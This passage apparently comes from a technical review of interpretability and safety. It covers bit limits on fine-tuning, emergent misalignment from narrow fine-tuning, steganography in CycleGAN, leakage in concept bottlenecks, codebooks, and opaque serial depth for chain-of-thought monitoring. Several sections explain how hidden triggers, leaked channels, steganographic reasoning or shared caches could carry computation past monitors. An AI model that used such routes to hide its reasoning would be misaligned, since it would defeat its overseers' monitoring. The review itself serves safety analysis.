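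It is also unclear whether the approach can handle more complex behaviour. In a comment on Gao's announcement of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how to scale it to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those related to deception, and using the sparse model in a safety case. This would help explain the dense model but would not restrict its capacity.

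### Later work on sparse networks

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues but doubted that the circuits reflect what the full model does. The pruning method found circuits that did well even on a nonsense task. Some circuits lacked attention patterns that were important in the full model, and some nodes had a different role in the circuit than in the full model. This may be because the choice of which nodes to keep contains enough information to assemble a new behaviour from parts that normally do something else. A pruning mask over 10,000 nodes contains up to 10,000 bits.

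*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights rather than circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers were individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. This kind of evidence is more useful for a capacity argument than evidence about circuits, because it could eventually show how many of all the weights remain unexplained.

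*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each MLP in its five-layer model, which writes short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their output for any token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict whether the neuron would fire on new text with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction loss. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's prediction almost fully, and the median was 12.

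This rule sets a fairly tight limit of about 153 bits per token on what can pass through the neurons of each MLP. Choosing 8 of 8,192 neurons takes about 89 bits, and eight strengths at 8 bits each add 64. The limit holds on every input and for any weights, but it doesn't cover the residual stream or the attention heads, which can carry information past the neurons.

The loss of ability was also moderate in this small model. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the prediction loss constant. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. Nobody has shown that the same trade-off holds for large language models.

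### How small a change of behaviour can be

Fine-tuning experiments show how few numbers can change what a large model does. A common method called LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it. In its smallest standard form, a rank-one adapter, the addition is the product of a column vector b and a row vector aᵀ:

W′ = W + b aᵀ.

For an input x, the adapter adds (a·x)b to the output. It reduces the input to one number, a·x, and shifts the output along one fixed direction, b, in proportion to that number.

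Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned chat models on narrow sets of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. The models then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, even when only a single rank-one adapter was trained. Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer parameters, just 13, and used fixed formulas to spread them over the weights of a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion parameters. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the model solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

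The table shows how much information such changes can hold. The rank-one adapter in the table applies to an MLP output matrix of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 5,120 rows and 13,824 columns, so a and b together have 18,944 entries.

| Change | Trained numbers | At 3.6 bits each | At 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one adapter | 18,944 | 8.5 kilobytes | 38 kilobytes |
| 13-parameter update | 13 | 47 bits | 208 bits |

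The 3.6-bit figure comes from whole networks that memorized random data, so it is only a rough guide for adapters. The 16-bit column is a strict upper limit for numbers stored at that precision. In both columns, the changes are tiny compared with the gigabytes of weights they modify.

### Switching on an ability or adding a new one

An update of 208 bits is equivalent to 26 characters of plain text, which is too little to hold a method for solving mathematical problems. This makes the results less alarming, because the original model must already have had almost everything it needed. The training presumably made the model use what it had more reliably. When Morris and colleagues fine-tuned on worked examples instead of using reinforcement learning, they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. A plausible reason is that the examples also contain wording and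 other details that the update absorbs, while a reward only indicates whether the answer was right.

The misalignment experiments suggest something similar. Their training examples covered a narrow subject, so they can't have supplied the content of harmful answers about other subjects. That content must have come from the original model, and the adapter made the model more likely to produce it.

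Changing a fixed model by B bits can produce at most 2^B different models. The change cannot produce a behaviour that takes more than B bits to specify even when the specification can use everything in the original model. If the original model already contains the behaviour, a few bits may be enough to select it, however complicated it is.

A bound in bits is therefore useful mainly for preventing a change from adding information that the model doesn't already have. A 208-bit change can't reliably add a random 256-bit password, and an 8-kilobyte change can't reliably add an arbitrary 1-megabyte file. But a change within either limit could still make the model deceive the user when it helps, because a model trained on human text already represents deception in many forms.

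Experiments can only set an upper bound on the number of bits a behaviour needs, which is a difficulty for a safety case. Each small adapter that produces the behaviour lowers the estimate, but a failed attempt may only mean that the training method was poor. Nobody has a practical way to prove that a behaviour needs many bits, except for content that is random or otherwise known to be new to the model.

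It can also be unclear whether an ability is new or already existed in the model. Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features from a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights. Training did not produce these functions, and no later layer uses them. Tests of what the model can currently do would not reveal them, but a small change could connect one to the output.

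The same applies to a hidden computation in a network that nobody has fine-tuned, except that the explained part plays the role of the original model. If the explained part includes knowledge of how to attack a computer system, the hidden part needs only a trigger and a way to use that knowledge. If developers have kept the knowledge out of the training data, the hidden part must also store it, and a limit of a few kilobytes could then prevent the attack.

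## Bottlenecks that let extra information through

Limiting a network's width or precision, or adding noise, restricts how much information passes through it, but not what that information is about. A developer can also try to control the content, for example by making a bottleneck hold a street map or a list of named concepts. If this works, an analyst could read the bottleneck and know everything that the rest of the network received. In several trained systems, however, the bottleneck also held a good deal of information besides the intended content.

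### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, learns to convert between two kinds of picture without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks judge whether the results look like real maps and real photographs. The training loss also includes

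‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

which is small only if converting an image and then converting it back returns the original.

A real map doesn't contain enough information to recover the exact photograph, because many photographs, differing in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, correspond to the same map. Yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. One reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map it was made from showed the roof as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in areas that looked empty.

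An ordinary image has plenty of room for such a signal. An image of 256 by 256 pixels might have three colour values per pixel, each on a scale of 256 levels. The network could leave each value alone or shift it up or down by one level without a viewer noticing. Each value would then carry log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, or about 39 kilobytes for the whole image, which is roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

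Chu and colleagues then added random noise to finished maps before converting them back. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels damaged the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little harm, so most of the information about the photograph was in the fine detail and not in the visible map. They ran all of these tests after training. If the noise had been present during training, the two networks might have learned a more robust code, as the recurrent networks of Oliva and Lago-Fernández did.

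The loss rewarded realistic maps and exact reconstructions, and a faint code in the map satisfied both, so concealment emerged without being rewarded directly. G also adapted to the code. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph. By the end, Chu and colleagues could make G output any aerial photograph they wanted by adding an invisible pattern to almost any map. The early and late layers of a language model are in a similar position to F and G, because they train together on one loss that does not favour readable messages between them.

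### Concept scores that leak

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input in two stages. A concept predictor scores the input on each of a list of named concepts, such as "fur" or "tail", and a label predictor then chooses the answer from those scores alone. A person can inspect the scores and correct a wrong one. The scores are usually soft concepts, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, rather than hard concepts, which can only be 0 or 1.

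Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the input that the concepts themselves do not. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. The concept predictor could score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. The label predictor can then tell them apart by comparing the two scores, which should not help because both animals have both features.

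Ten binary concepts can carry at most 10 bits, or 1,024 messages, while ten scores stored at 16 bits each can carry up to 160 bits. Suppose each score is one of 65,536 evenly spaced levels, and an analyst reads anything above one half as "present". The predictor can then output any of 32,768 levels without changing the analyst's reading, which leaves 15 free bits in each score and 150 in all ten. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8 bits, so a single score can encode the species while also giving the correct value of its own concept.

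Soft scores can leak extra information even when the concept predictor was not trained on the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits. They trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", froze it, and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The correct value of both concepts was "no" for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Each score depends on how close an image lies to the boundary of the concept, so the two scores preserve part of the layout of the data. For example, an image that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher "is a four" score than one that looks nothing like a four.

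Leakage grows when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of them hold. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can work out the answer in half of the cases and must guess the rest, which gives 75% accuracy. A model with only two concept scores, trained on the concepts and the answer together, was right more than 90% of the time. Adding an unlabelled third score didn't reliably help, because information about the missing concept often stayed mixed into the first two scores instead of moving to the third.

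### Forcing scores to 0 or 1

Rounding each score removes the 15 spare bits. Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard models on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained some soft models on concepts and species together and varied the weight of the concepts in the loss.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, concept weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
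| Soft, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted in light of the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The measure in the third row is strict because it requires all 112 concepts to be right, so the result doesn't show that the concepts lost all connection to their names. If errors were independent, a model that got each concept right 94% of the time would get all 112 right only 0.1% of the time. Still, the model identified the species four times out of five, even though it almost never got every concept right. The concept list was also complete for this task, so a missing concept can't explain the leakage.

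Havasi and colleagues exposed the problem more directly by replacing predicted scores with the true values. This improved the hard models but made the jointly trained soft models worse. The soft models still made mistakes when every concept was correct, because setting a score to exactly 0 or 1 erased information in its decimals that the label predictor had learned to use.

Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 limits it to one bit, but 112 rounded scores can still carry 112 bits. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts, each dividing the space of possible images along a random plane. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones. With one concept, a network given only the 0-or-1 values was right 55.8% of the time. With 100 concepts it reached 78.3%, compared with 92.4% for soft scores and 99% for the original pixels.

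The hard models of Havasi and colleagues resist leakage partly because the two predictors train separately on true concept values, so they can't develop a shared code during training. Someone who sets the weights of both predictors could still build in such a code, for example by using eight of the 112 concepts to encode a number, and the rounding would not interfere.

When concepts were missing from the list, Havasi and colleagues gave the hard model a side channel of extra unnamed binary values, up to 100 for the birds. This recovered the accuracy that soft models had gained through leakage, and corrections to the named concepts still worked. Chu and colleagues similarly suggested giving CycleGAN an extra image channel to carry the photograph's details openly. Such a channel separates out the unexplained information so that it can be counted, but doesn't explain what the information means.

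### Separating the concept from the rest

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. If X is the input, C the true value of a concept and Z the score, the total information in the score splits into two parts:

I(X; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C).

A concept score can carry information about the concept and also information about the input that knowing the concept would not provide. Training on concept labels increases the first kind but does nothing to reduce the second, so a score could encode the whole input and still satisfy the training objective.

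Their remedy adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score and penalises the score's distance from a fixed target, 3 if a binary concept is present and −3 if it is absent. To measure leakage, they left some attributes that matter for the task out of the concept list, then calculated what share of the uncertainty about those attributes the scores removed, beyond what the concepts already reveal.

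| Images | Leakage, ordinary concept model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the named concepts alone support only about 25% accuracy, and the ordinary model got the other 75 points from information its concepts were not supposed to contain. Its scores even retained some information about an object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. The remedy removed the leakage on simple artificial images but hardly changed it on real photographs. It also wouldn't stop a planted trigger, because it only penalizes an average.

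Such losses of accuracy are one reason to tolerate leakage, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against treating all leakage as undesirable. A developer who mainly wants correct answers may well agree, but in a safety case the leaked information has to count as unexplained, even if it is useful.

Leakage is easy to overlook because it doesn't hurt performance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that shuffles the concepts, so the accuracy of a model that relies on their meaning should fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. A widely used type of model that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly, because its label predictor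 uses continuous scores.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores leakage by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version 0.108. An energy-based model scored 0.002, but only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the label from the image. This second path around the bottleneck is a defeater that a test of the bottleneck alone would have missed.

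### Concept bottlenecks in language models

No list of named concepts holds enough information to predict the next word of arbitrary text, so language models with a concept layer usually have a second path beside it. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds an unlabelled layer for general context. During training, a classifier learns to detect the named concepts in that layer, while the layer learns to make the classifier fail. This keeps concept information that the classifier can detect out of the unlabelled layer, but it doesn't limit what else the layer carries.

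The largest model of this kind is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. According to the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 concepts with human-supplied meanings, about 100,000 concepts that it found during training, and a residual for whatever is left. *Steerling-8B*, also from Guide Labs, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each predicted token comes from the concept module. The residual can therefore contribute up to 16% on average, and this percentage doesn't measure how many bits of information it carries. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) specifies that the strength of each concept is a probability, so its decimals can carry extra information, as with any soft score. The concept module also reads the hidden state of a transformer, which has already done the computation that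 decides which concepts to activate.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares ways of handling the residual in small language models. In its preferred design, the residual can reuse concept information but can't affect the interpretable part of the model. That design did better than one modelled on Steerling, in which training discourages the residual from encoding concepts and so reduces its capacity. In both designs, the residual still contributes to the full model's output, so a hidden computation in the residual could change what the model writes.

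Ordinary text might also work as a readable bottleneck. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) classify images from written captions alone. They call the design leakage-free by construction, although a captioner could in principle encode a message in its choice of words.

### Discrete codebooks

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) limited the number of possible messages without deciding in advance what they should mean. They gave a pretrained transformer codebooks, each a list of learned vectors called codes. At each codebook, the network replaces its activation vector with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. Further training lets the network adapt to this replacement.

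A code is either on or off, so its strength carries no information. The only information is the choice of codes, and a codebook of n codes passes at most

log2 C(n, k) bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k codes from n. With 10,000 codes, this rounds up to 14 bits for k = 1, 91 bits for k = 8 and 804 bits for k = 100. An ordinary vector of 1,024 activations at 16 bits holds 16,384. The sparse MLPs of Korznikov and colleagues also keep eight neurons on at a time, but their strengths add another 64 bits.

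Tamkin and colleagues' main language model had 410 million parameters, 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. They placed codebooks on either every attention head or every MLP, and trained the model on Wikipedia articles. The bit counts below are for the default codebook size of 10,000 codes.

| Codebooks | Bits per token per layer | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit from codebooks | 50.5% |
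| Each attention head, k = 8 | 1,456 | 46.7% |
| Each attention head, k = 64 | about 8,900 | 48.4% |
| Each MLP, k = 100 | 804 | 42.5% |
| Each MLP, split into 16 groups, k = 64 | about 8,900 | 48.5% |

An ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 46.8%, so using eight codes per head lowered accuracy about as much as removing three-fifths of the parameters. In a one-layer model that writes children's stories, eight codes per head lowered accuracy less, from 59.3% to 57.9%. Both ways of recovering accuracy in the Wikipedia model let far more information through.

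The 91-bit figure is for one codebook, and the model has 384 of them when they are placed on the attention heads. Together they can pass about 35,000 bits per token, over twice what the 16-bit vector holds. Tamkin and colleagues also left the residual stream unrestricted, because deep networks are hard to train without it. When only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLPs can write to this stream freely. The attention codebooks do limit the information passed between tokens, since all of it goes through the heads.

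Many codes had a recognisable meaning. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a machine with 100 states, using one code per codebook. Individual codes identified the current state with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the MLP codes with those of another state made the network predict as if the machine were in that state. In the Wikipedia model, switching on the codes for football raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%.

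Other codes were harder to interpret, and some followed no discernible pattern. One code in the story model responded to passages about fighting, but it could fire on the word "the" and not on "quarrel" next to it. In the later layers of the state-machine model, a single code often stood for several states that led to similar predictions. The 14-bit limit holds for all of these codes, even those nobody can interpret.

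### The difference between quantity and meaning

A codebook limits how much information passes through a bottleneck but doesn't fix its meaning, whereas a concept label assigns a meaning but can let other information through. By the formula that Almudévar and colleagues use, a capacity limit on the total information, I(X; Z), also limits the part that the concept doesn't explain, which can be at most the capacity minus the information about the concept. A capacity limit therefore fixes the meaning only when the intended content fills the channel.

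The true value of a hard concept that is present in half of all inputs contains exactly one bit. A predictor that is always right uses the whole bit for the concept, so nothing else can pass. If the predictor is wrong 10% of the time, the score carries only 0.53 bits about the concept, which leaves up to 0.47 bits for something else. The network can encode this extra information in which inputs it gets wrong, and the errors would look like ordinary mistakes to an analyst. Ten such concepts leave up to 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 cases.

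A trigger requires far less spare capacity. If the predictor is wrong on one input in a million, the spare capacity averages only about 0.00002 bits per input, but those few errors can produce a combination that never occurs otherwise, such as an animal with both fur and scales. Someone who sets the weights could make the label predictor misbehave whenever it receives that combination. A filter that rejects impossible combinations would block this trigger, but it would not block a trigger that uses a merely rare combination.

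## Opaque serial depth in language models

Concept lists and codebooks add a readable point to a network. Language models that reason in writing already have one in their chain of thought, the intermediate text they write before answering. Another program can check this text for signs of harmful intent. The architecture limits how many consecutive steps a model can take between one written token and the next, and researchers have calculated this limit for existing large models.

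### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer generates text one token at a time, making one forward pass through its layers, from first to last, for each token. Information moves to later layers through the residual stream and to later tokens through attention. Attention in layer 10 can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but not what layer 11 computed there. A chain of internal steps can therefore go through the layers only once, however long the text is. To continue the computation after the last layer, the model has to generate a token and process it starting at the first layer.

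*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concluded that a model has to write down some of its reasoning if a task needs enough steps in sequence. A written token can also carry far less information than the model's residual stream. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits, while the residual stream of the largest Gemma 3 model holds about 86,000 bits per token at 16-bit precision.

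This argument does not establish how many steps a model can take before it has to write something. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah at Google DeepMind defined opaque serial depth to answer that question.

### Measuring depth with circuits

The simplest measure would be the number of layers, but it is unclear what should count as one. A normalization step might or might not be a layer, and an attention module does more work in sequence than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead imagine breaking the whole calculation down into a circuit of simple gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. For a network f with S parameters,

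Depth(f) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f and whose size is polynomial in S.

Taking the smallest depth makes the result independent of how programmers wrote the network. The limit on size rules out lookup tables, which list the correct output for every possible input. Such a table can be much shallower than the network, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the input.

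An analyst then marks certain points as readable, which for an ordinary language model are its input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any calculation that runs between readable points without passing through another one. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is practically impossible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. That bound may be higher than the true depth, but this error doesn't make a model look safer than it is.

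Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method on an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights at the same time (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step).
- Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step).
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps).

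The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log2 n steps, rounded up, so extra width adds very little depth. With 4,096 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, the depth would be 29, although the connection between the two layers would require about a million times as many multiplications.

### Gemma 3 and other architectures

For the Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues added up the steps in every attention module, MLP and normalization, with these results:

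| Model | Layers | Depth for a text of T tokens | Depth at the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log2 T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. At the maximum text length, each layer contributes between 169 and 199 steps, and doubling the length of the text adds at most 20 steps in total. A step is a single operation such as an addition or multiplication, so 11,662 steps correspond to far fewer steps of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some ways of making the circuit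 shallower.

Other architectures can take many more steps without writing anything. A recurrent network passes its internal state directly from one token to the next, so each new token can extend the chain of steps unless noise erases the state. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first layer instead of writing a token. COCONUT, which Meta researchers proposed in 2024, works this way. The next table gives the growth rates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived for L layers, T tokens and activation vectors of length D. The last column applies them to a model with 50 layers, 10,000 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, assuming that all the tokens in the latent case are reasoning steps. These figures leave out constant factors, so only their ratios are meaningful.

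| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) | about 1,300 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | about 120,000 |
| Continuous latent reasoning with N steps | L N (log T + log D) | about 13 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | no limit in terms of L, T and D | – |

The third row assumes that nobody can read the vectors the model feeds back to itself. If an interpretability method could reliably translate them into words, they would count as readable, and the depth would fall to that of one forward pass.

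Brown-Cohen and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Their example has 91 billion parameters and uses 11 billion for any one token. Their program calculates a depth of 4,096 for it, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model. Most of this difference comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in the example and 48 in Gemma. At Gemma's depth per layer, 28 layers would have a depth of about 6,600. Experts let a developer add parameters in parallel instead of in sequence, but a mixture-of-experts model with more layers would still be deeper.

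### Parallel work and the meaning of the text

Opaque serial depth doesn't limit how much a model can compute in parallel. Within one forward pass, a model can compare thousands of options, recall facts about each and pick the best, provided that no option takes a long chain of dependent steps to evaluate. A hidden trigger needs very little depth, because checking for a phrase and switching to a different behaviour take only a few layers.

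Complexity theory gives some reason to think that planning is different. If widely believed conjectures are true, some planning problems can be solved by an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but not by any circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. These results concern growth rates, so they don't show that any particular harmful plan takes more than 11,662 steps. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of argument. They agreed that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low, and Irving called a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay interprets "hundreds" as hundreds of layers, since existing models already take more than a hundred elementary steps.

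The measure also assumes that readable text means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking this by testing whether someone who sees only the text can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by considering what training rewarded. A model that learned to write by imitating people should use words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument, because it rewards any text that helps the model reach a correct answer, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that imitation still shapes the text more, but that much more reinforcement learning could change this.

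If the assumption fails, the calculated depth is far too low. A model might hide a second message in ordinary-looking sentences (steganography), much as CycleGAN hid photographs in maps. The hidden computation could then continue from one token to the next. For Gemma 3 27B with a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, the upper bound on depth would rise from 11,662 steps to nearly 12 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle use undetectable codes, and they expect that fine-tuning would eventually get a model to use them.

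One way to look for such a code is to replace the written reasoning with a paraphrase and see whether the model's performance falls. The paraphrasing has to be frequent, because a model that writes several coded steps before the first paraphrase can then state their result in plain words, which the paraphrase will preserve.

Even honest text may not explain how a model reached its conclusion. Text diffusion models write a whole passage at once and then revise it repeatedly. If the answer changes from 8 to 7 between drafts, neither draft may give the reason. The definition still counts each draft as a readable point, so the model's opaque serial depth is that of a single revision.

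### Redwood Research's version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, tried to turn that decision into rules that someone can apply before training starts. A token counts as readable if it meets four conditions:

- The model learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
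- Virtually all the possible outputs come from that training, so the developer hasn't added vectors or new tokens without a human meaning.
- The developer hasn't changed the model so that the tokens stand for some other kind of data, such as encoded activations.
- Training doesn't treat the token as an adjustable number that it can fine-tune to suit the layers that read it.

Reinforcement learning satisfies these conditions even if it makes the chain of thought illegible. Redwood Research chose conditions that allow this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will stay. A low score therefore shows that a model's reasoning passes through tokens that started out as ordinary language, though people may no longer be able to understand them.

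Redwood Research also changed the circuits so that each gate can apply any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit can have at most 10^26 gates. A fixed size limit works for a single model, whereas one that is "polynomial in the number of parameters" is precise only for a family of growing networks. The new gates can do more in one step, such as multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the results and applying ReLU. Some normalization steps can also run in parallel with others. These changes lower the figure for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so depths are comparable only if they were calculated under the same rules.

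For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ L (4 log2 D + log2 T + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of length 16,384 and a text of a million tokens would have a depth of about 9,300. In Redwood Research's survey, no open model that reasons in text exceeded 17,000. Depth has grown only slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters that a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth would double every three to four years. A change of architecture could increase it much faster.

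| Design | Effect on depth under Redwood Research's rules |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought that becomes garbled during training | None |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | None |
| Mamba and DeltaNet (restricted forms of recurrence) | Moderate increase |
| Looped transformer, which repeats its layers before each token | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| COCONUT, or new tokens with no human meaning | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
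| Unreadable memories that the model writes and later reads | Grows with the longest chain of memories |

Mamba and DeltaNet pass a state from token to token, but a circuit can calculate their results in parallel with only moderate extra depth, so they score much lower than the growth rate for general recurrent networks would suggest. The two versions of the measure disagree about some cases, such as models that feed a weighted mixture of several possible next tokens back into the network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable, while Redwood Research would not, because the model's training to imitate text never included such mixtures.

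Redwood Research admits that its measure misclassifies DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of the model's 61 layers runs two repeated normalizations, and each normalization adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. A normalization processes only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do dangerous reasoning. Kimi-K3, which uses a form of DeltaNet, is a less clear case. Redwood Research considers its greater depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from additional layers.

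The measure can also miss an increase in parallel work. If several deeply recurrent models switch from exchanging text to exchanging activations, their opaque serial depth may hardly change, but they can do far more unreadable computation together. Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking the total number of operations that a group of models can perform without communicating through readable tokens.

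### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a report in The Information that Astra used "recurrent depth", which would make it a looped transformer. Safety researchers worried that more of its reasoning would be hidden. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

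If that is right, looping by itself changes little. A 32-layer model that runs its layers twice takes as many steps as a 64-layer model that runs them once. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, pointed out that looping adds computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and that making a model larger would also let it write fewer reasoning steps.

Pachocki's comparison is less reassuring if OpenAI's models became shallower after GPT-4. Redwood Research thinks it is plausible that the most capable models before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times deeper than its predecessors.

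Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised the possibility that OpenAI had set the number of loops low but could easily increase it. Some looped models allow this. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, used an average of 32 loops in training and could run with 64. But larger looped models have used fewer loops. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the largest published one has 20 billion parameters and uses only two. The essay's guess for Astra is three or four.

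A more technical objection concerns the cache where a transformer stores intermediate results from earlier tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own part of the cache, so a layer never reads what later layers computed. A looped model can save memory by having several loops share a part. Suppose it runs ten loops per token but its cache only has room for the results of five. The sixth loop then overwrites what the first loop stored, and when the model processes the next token, its first loop reads the sixth loop's results. Information therefore moves from a later loop to an earlier one without passing through text.

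Each new token can then add about five loops to the chain. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be 5,000 loops long, even if the visible text is meaningless filler and the model never runs more than ten loops for any one token. The Huginn paper describes a cache of this kind. In his statement, Pachocki didn't specify whether the depth is for one token or a whole answer, or how Astra's cache works. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that Astra shares its cache this way, and looped models with a fixed number of loops can instead give each loop its own part of the cache.

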